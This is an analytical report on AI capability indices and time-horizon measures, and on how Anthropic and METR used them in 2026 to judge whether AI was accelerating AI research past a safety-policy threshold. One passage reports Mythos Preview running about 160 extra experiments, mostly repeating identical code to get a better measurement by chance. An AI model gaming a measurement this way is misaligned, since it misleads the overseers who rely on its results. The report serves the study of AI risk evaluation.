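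Human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's horizons are therefore better evidence of the pace of progress than of whether a model has passed a fixed number of hours.

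The uncertainty is greatest for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more in the suite it used in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. A developer with a threshold of one working day could not have told from this result whether the model was above it.

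### Converting index points into hours

The ECI uses many more benchmarks than METR's suite, so a conversion from index points to hours would combine a broad measure with a familiar unit. Ho and colleagues estimated one from models that had both a capability score and a time horizon:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is capability on their original scale, and the result is in minutes. They fitted the line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variance in log horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. For GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, the formula gives about three hours, while METR originally measured 2.3 hours.

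Under this formula, the horizon doubles with each increase of 0.19 in C, or about 4.5 ECI points. At 14 points a year, it doubles roughly every four months. Small differences in C have large effects over long extrapolations. Ho and colleagues forecast a C of around 4.4 for October 2028, which converts to about 1,900 hours, but 4.5 would give about 2,800.

In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Barry used the same approach to predict the time horizons of two new Claude models from their AECI scores. Anthropic had published only a chart, so he read the scores off it. His fitted line explained more than 99% of the variance in log 50% horizon among earlier models.

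| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

Barry warned that METR could not confirm the 40.3 hours, because its longest task took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that METR gave no precise figure because only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The 80% horizon was within the measurable range, at 3 hours and 6 minutes according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). That is a little over half of Barry's prediction for it. Some of the gap may be because METR tested an early version.

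Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, had predicted about 16 hours from a different set of capability scores. Donahue's line also fitted closely, explaining 97.7% of the variance among 14 reasoning models. The two lines fitted past models almost perfectly but gave 16 and 40 hours for the next one. A close fit is weak evidence about a model beyond the range of the data, which is where a developer would want to put a threshold.

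METR has since added much longer tasks to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about one working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues' formula comes close to this horizon, although it is a year old and was fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 corresponds to 3.32 on the original scale, for which the formula gives 36 hours.

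The conversion still assumes that general capability and skill at software tasks rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a case where they don't. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, which implies a horizon about a third longer. But on Epoch AI's separate software index, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

### Can AI models' answers replace the stopwatch?

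Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, looked for a way to estimate human times from AI models' results. They fitted the two-parameter IRT model to individual tasks from METR's suite and four other benchmarks, then compared the estimated difficulties with the human times METR had recorded for its 170 tasks. The relationship was close to a straight line:

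log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variance. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26, so a task five units harder than a ten-minute task should take a person nearly ten hours.

Liu and colleagues used the line to predict human times on two benchmarks they hadn't used to set it. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the time of the first human team to solve the challenge. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched people's rough time categories better than the estimates Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. Liu and colleagues had to leave out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, so the method can estimate times for existing tasks more cheaply but can't extend the scale past what models can do.

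BRIDGE also found that the best models' horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run trend. This is only partly independent confirmation, because BRIDGE used METR's tasks and times to calibrate its line. The estimates of the horizons themselves agreed less well. BRIDGE put the leading models of 2025 at 1 to 2.5 hours, while METR put Claude Opus 4.5, one of those models, at about five. A developer with a three-hour threshold would have concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed it using METR's estimate, but not using BRIDGE's.

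The relationship between human time and AI difficulty may not be a straight line either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed it to curve in an analysis of 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly any harder for models than two-minute ones. Elsewhere it was close to straight. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line can explain 81% of the variance and still miss the flat stretch, because the wide range of task lengths, from seconds to many hours, dominates the fit. For thresholds of a day or more, the flat stretch matters mainly when someone uses early progress to predict when models will reach them.

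### People as reference points

A threshold such as "expert level" would be easier to apply if experts had a position on the scale. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treated groups of people as if they were AI models and added their scores from published studies to Ho and colleagues' data. The values in the last column below come from applying the formula for time horizons to the results, and are approximate because the Lab refitted the scale.

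| Group | Capability | Equivalent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 5 seconds |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 3 minutes |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2 hours |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 10 hours |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 3,100 hours |

By this measure, AI models passed domain experts in 2025, and the Lab projects that they will reach top performers around October 2027. But the human horizons in the table are implausibly short. An average person can finish tasks that take longer than five seconds, and a domain expert can work on a problem for months. People's advantage over AI models has been in long pieces of work, but most of the human scores come from short questions. If a developer set one threshold at "domain expert" and another at "a month of human work", AI models could reach them years apart, even though a domain expert can do a month of work.

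General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also had very little data, with only two to four scores for most groups. The domain expert's position depends on two results from GPQA Diamond and an estimate for MMLU. The top performer's position depends on the scores of the best player of a geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Lab also removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles that people find easy but AI models have done poorly on. With those benchmarks included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The later four-ability index avoids this problem, but it also has few human scores.

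### Levels with descriptions

Another approach is to define each level before testing any model. ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) rates questions on 18 dimensions, each with a rubric from level 0 to level 5 and above. On spatial and physical reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing instructions for assembling a complex machine is level 5. For most fields of knowledge, level 3 means secondary school, level 4 an undergraduate degree, and level 5 graduate study or beyond. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and people checked a sample.

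A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, when the questions demand no more than that level on any other dimension. Unlike on the ECI, adding new models doesn't change old scores, because the difficulties come from the rubrics. Raters can also assign a level to a problem every model has failed. A developer could set a threshold as a profile, such as level 5 in both natural science and logical reasoning, so that a high score in one would not make up for a low score in the other.

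The current version is too easy to use for setting a threshold. None of its questions is rated above 5, and the best models have passed level 5 on every dimension. "Graduate study or beyond" also covers both a new doctoral student and the few hundred world-leading specialists CB-2 describes, so a weapons threshold would need levels 6 and 7, written by people who know how those two groups differ. The questions are also text-only, and the models had no tools.

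The scoring also has a weakness, because a model's poor ability in one dimension can lower its score in another. ADeLe estimates each ability from questions on which that dimension is the most demanding. If a model is excellent at mathematics but poor at biology, it may fail a question that needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 biology. Even if it fails because of the biology, the failure counts against its mathematics.

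The OECD has developed simpler scales with more than 50 outside experts. The scales cover nine human abilities, each with five levels, and the top level is full human equivalence. The OECD places current AI systems at level 2 or 3. These levels are easy to understand, but with only five per ability, AI systems could improve for years without moving up a level.

### A 40-hour threshold

To see how precise a converted threshold would be, suppose a score of 150 on a developer's index corresponds to a horizon of 8 hours, and the horizon doubles every 5 points. The developer wants to set its threshold at 40 hours, a working week.

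1. Going from 8 hours to 40 is a fivefold increase, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 doublings.
2. At 5 points per doubling, that is 11.6 points, so the threshold is 161.6.
3. A new model scores exactly 161.6, with a standard error of 4 points. Its 95% interval extends 7.8 points in each direction, which is 1.57 doublings, or a factor of about 3.
4. The model's horizon is therefore between about 13 and 119 hours.

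The developer can't tell whether the model can do two days of work or three weeks. This range includes only the uncertainty in the model's score. If the conversion has a standard error equivalent to 3 points, the combined standard error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the range widens to 10–156 hours. The error from human times could be larger still, since ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 equals 6 points on this scale.

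### From tasks to harm

Even an exact horizon would describe only success on tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can grade most of them, whereas real work often depends on other people and on unstated goals. METR found that models did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee.

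An uplift trial tests the link more directly by measuring how much an AI model improves what people can do. For the pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which trains a language model further. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference comes from better researchers choosing the newer model.

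The result covers only one task. If such tasks take up 40% of a researcher's time and the rest of the work goes no faster, the researcher works only about 1.2 times as fast overall. The trial also compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much faster people worked with AI than without it. CB-2 compares a team with what it could have done using the AI of 2023, so the control group would need a model from that year.

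Trials with several models could link scores on an index to effects on people. Suppose that novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of a weapons process, and that 5% succeed without AI, while 6%, 10% and 22% succeed with models that score 140, 150 and 160. If threat specialists decide that tripling the success rate to 15% is unacceptable, an S-curve between the last two results puts the threshold at about 155. The developer can then use the index to estimate where later models fall relative to that threshold before running another trial.

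Each trial has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 5% to 15%, a developer needs about 140 novices in each group. The anchor also depends on the users, since a model that triples novices' success may do little for experts, or the reverse. The anchor may also need updating when a new kind of model reaches the same index score with different strengths. A trial can't cover the last step, from the stand-in to a real attack, so specialists still have to judge how many people would attempt one and what else might stop them.

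### How wide should the safety margin be?

In the 40-hour example, a developer that waits for an estimate of 161.6 will miss half of the models exactly at the threshold. Because a miss is far worse than a false alarm here, the developer should act at a lower score.

If missing a dangerous model is M times as bad as a false alarm, a developer minimises its expected loss by acting once the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 / (1 + M). The table applies this rule to a threshold of 161.6, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that the developer has no other evidence about the model.

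| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance exceeds | Trigger if the standard error is 4 | Trigger if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 161.6 | 161.6 |
| 19 times | 5% | 155.0 | 158.3 |
| 99 times | 1% | 152.3 | 157.0 |

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at 155.0, which corresponds to a 16-hour horizon instead of 40. At 14 points a year, models reach that score about five and a half months before they reach the score for 40 hours. Halving the standard error would let the developer act almost three months later, so a developer that wants fewer restrictions has a reason to pay for better tests. A fixed buffer, such as the sixfold scaling-up in Anthropic's original policy, provides a weaker incentive because it stays the same however good the tests are.

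The margin has to cover errors in the score and the possibility that experts put the threshold in the wrong place. If their choice has a standard error of 3 points, the total standard error rises to 5 points and the 5% trigger falls to 153.4. The margin also has to cover improvement between assessments, which is about 3.5 points in three months, and a released model may become more capable as users find better tools for it.

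A wide margin produces many false alarms. A model with a true ability of 155.0 would set off the trigger half the time, even though its horizon is well under half of the one the threshold is meant to catch. False alarms do much less harm if the trigger starts an uplift trial instead of delaying a release. M is then larger, so the developer can set the trigger lower.

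## What happened when a safety framework used an index?

In April 2026 Anthropic began to use a latent scale, the AECI, under its safety policy. It tracked its models' scores over time and treated a faster rise as a reason to investigate, but didn't set a cut score.

Anthropic used the index to help assess whether AI had reached the threshold for automated research, which at that point was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic was concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It wanted the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress became extremely fast.

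### Ruling out a feedback loop

Test scores don't show how much AI contributed to a new model, because progress also depends on staff, tools and computing power. Anthropic therefore first measured the overall pace of progress. If the pace hadn't risen, AI couldn't have doubled it. If it had risen, Anthropic would still need to determine whether AI was the cause and whether the gain in capabilities would speed up later progress too.

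The logic is sound, but it works only if the index can detect an acceleration, and a wide margin of error can hide one for months. The check is also delayed because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, so a steady trend in April can't rule out a doubling that began in March.

Anthropic needed new evidence because its research tasks had become too easy for its models, and surveys of its own staff were a weak substitute. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR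 asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

### How Anthropic built the AECI

Anthropic combined its own results with Epoch AI's public data. Most of the roughly 300 models came from the public data, while most of the hundreds of benchmarks were internal. Few models and benchmarks had results in both sets, so the two were weakly linked. Comparisons between Claude models are therefore more reliable than comparisons between Claude and other companies' models.

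The index scores each setting of a model, such as a level of reasoning effort, separately. The trend includes only models that beat all earlier ones, each at its best setting, which leaves few data points. Taking the best of several noisy estimates also slightly favours models with more settings.

Anthropic estimated the margin of error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of a model's scores as its interval. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the refits share most of their benchmarks and so tend to give similar scores. For a simple average of independent results, the standard deviation across refits on 80% of the data is only half the true standard error.

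The intervals also don't account for bias in the set of benchmarks as a whole. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that AECI scores correlate well with METR's time horizons and suggests that both may depend heavily on programming tasks.

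Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the result held. It refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. If they all had, a break at Mythos Preview would have meant little.

### The bend in April 2026

Anthropic calculated the slope ratio three times, once with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

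A single unusual model can produce a range like that. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and its scores rise by one point a month. Then a new model scores six points above the trend. The table shows the slope from each breakpoint to the new model.

| Breakpoint | Months to the new model | Points gained | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 3 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Two models back | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
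| Three models back | 9 | 15 | 1.7 |

All three ratios describe the same jump, so they can't show whether the pace has changed permanently or one model was exceptional. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

Anthropic reported that its checks confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio, but it also concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method. The upward direction seems to have been robust, but the threshold was a doubling, so the size mattered too.

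### Four reasons for finding the threshold not crossed

The bend ended the easy route of ruling out an acceleration, so Anthropic had to explain why AI wasn't responsible. It gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the gains, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic admitted that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research, but it gave outside reviewers more information. People may misjudge how much a tool helped them, but METR's later work gives the claim some support. In November, METR judged that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

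Anthropic also argued that the index reflects past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. If AI had caused the bend, the models responsible would be those that helped build Mythos Preview, and nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. This is correct, but it weakens the index as a safeguard, because by the time scores show what a model contributed, its developer is already using a newer one.

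The third argument was that Mythos Preview made technical staff about four times as productive as they would be without AI, by their own average estimate. Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power to test ideas, so faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor. It estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it saw.

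That last figure looks too high. The estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works as follows when applied to Anthropic's own example of a normal year.

1. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so a double-speed year needs an 81-fold advance.
2. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.
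3. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. On the same assumptions, a true fourfold speed-up of labour would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at 1.75 times. Redwood Research still thought a doubling unlikely, because it doubted that staff were doing all their work four times as fast, which is a much larger gain than finishing certain tasks in a quarter of the time.

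By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold uplift from internal models, which is enough for a doubling by Cotra's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's.

Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is evidence against spectacular breakthroughs. But AI could double the pace through thousands of small savings, and Anthropic had checked only the striking claims.

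Anthropic based the decision mainly on its staff's daily experience rather than on any of these. That experience suggested that Mythos Preview was far from able to replace senior researchers. Once, after finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a better measurement by chance. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months' work on its tools. This small survey has the same weakness that METR criticised in the February report.

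An outside test gave more favourable results. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work. But the project had clear goals and quick feedback, unlike much research.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It ran the interviews and the other checks because of the index, but its decision depended on judgements that a score could not replace.

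### Did the bend continue?

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, later in April. Anthropic also corrected one of the anchors that fix the AECI's scale and reported that Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Correcting an anchor can change every score, but if the correction only shifts or stretches the scale, the ratio of two slopes stays the same because both change by the same factor.

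Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it didn't extend the frontier. Its result therefore couldn't show how fast the frontier was moving, even though it made Mythos Preview look like a possible one-off.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was on the expected trendline and well below the company's human engineers in AI research. METR also found the model roughly on trend, based on its own tests and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. Being on trend is reassuring only if the trend reflects the earlier pace of progress. If the pace has already doubled, a model that matches the faster trend is further evidence of the doubling.

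Anthropic kept a section on the AECI in the July report on Claude Opus 5, followed by one on internal measures. By then, the index was one of several sources of evidence.

### A new wording and a private estimate

The July version of the policy changed what Anthropic had to compare. As Cotra points out, the threshold now covers acceleration that Anthropic observes *or expects*. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the work. The August risk report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, described the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

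The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose scores rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI helped, but by 12 points a year in the fastest sustained period. If they now rise by 22 points a year, the pace is 2.2 times the average but only 1.8 times the fastest rate.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated, so they no longer measured improvement. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than before.

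The private version was closer to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since "less than two" places the figure below the threshold without showing how close it is.

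METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

The August report also gave an example of what the index could miss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Model 2, a system Anthropic planned to use only internally. It scored 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, equal to about a month of progress. But it made a large jump over Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't trained Model 2 in as many general skills because it was meant for research. If so, the index understated the ability that mattered most for this threshold.

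### The autumn models

Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and judged the model to be well below its human researchers. METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks.

Later that month, METR (2026) separated two questions about Opus 5.5 that a single slope can't distinguish: whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while the model was in development. A bend in the index is mainly relevant to the second question. METR had ten business days and five tasks, and stressed that it wasn't verifying whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold.

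Meanwhile, the estimates of acceleration kept rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding recent internal models ruled that out and raised the estimate to about 1.9 times. An outsider following only released models would therefore have seen the acceleration later than Anthropic could.

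### METR's independent assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic supplied free computing for the analysis but paid METR nothing.

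METR compared growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval for the main estimate implies roughly even odds that the true ratio is above 2, even before allowing for the choice of method. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. It was also unsure how far the result applies to other work, and noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

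METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores the misleading ones. The AECI is poorly suited to deciding between these explanations because it has few links between Anthropic's models and those of other developers. It also matters whose progress the threshold covers, since a ratio of 1.4 is well short of a doubling.

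METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 by which the new pace exceeds the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about AI's share.

The assessment also undermines an assumption behind the April decision. Anthropic had argued that AI would be unlikely to cause a dramatic acceleration unless it could replace many senior researchers or had extreme specialised skills. METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but attributed most of a near-doubling to AI. If METR is right, checking whether a model can replace senior staff is a poor way to rule out a large acceleration.

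Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AECI estimate was the main part METR could publish, so it has more weight in the public debate than it had in METR's own judgement.

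One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Mowshowitz notes that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The news briefing *Ghosts in the Machine* (2026) reports that the company's October 26 prospectus did not mention nearing the threshold. In the November 2 version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only after it happened, a delay to be expected when the measure is based on finished models.

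METR's assessment came out on November 5. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The pace had roughly doubled and AI was a plausible cause, and Cotra reads the policy as requiring only that.

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, nevertheless found that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's tests did little to settle the question, because METR made its observations in September, before finishing the wider assessment, and was mainly judging whether the model could fully automate AI research. It referred readers to the wider assessment for the pace of research at Anthropic.

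On November 10 Anthropic filed another version of its prospectus, stating that it had now met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its current models.

Zinner thinks the two documents are compatible, because one covers a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The July wording allows this reading, since it counts expected progress. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers over the Mythos 5.2 report, days after METR had put the acceleration at about 1.9. The accusation goes too far, because 1.9 is slightly below 2 and the margin of error is wide. But Mowshowitz has a point about the question Anthropic asked. The acceleration part of the threshold concerns a company's pace of progress over time, not a single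 model. If Anthropic assesses it model by model, each new release can fall short even while the overall trend passes the threshold.

Other measures were also inconclusive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, calculated that eight times as much code of the same quality would make researchers more than twice as productive. Under Cotra's assumptions, though, doubling researchers' labour raises the overall pace to only about 1.2 times its previous level.

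With the AECI, Anthropic had a published trend that outsiders could dispute, and in April the company used it to look for causes it might not otherwise have examined. In November, the pace measured by the index was so close to a doubling that the choice of baseline, breakpoint or models could decide the result. Anthropic then based its determination on expectations about models that had no public scores. It redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including details of its forecasts, so outsiders can't tell how much the index contributed to those expectations.

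On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.
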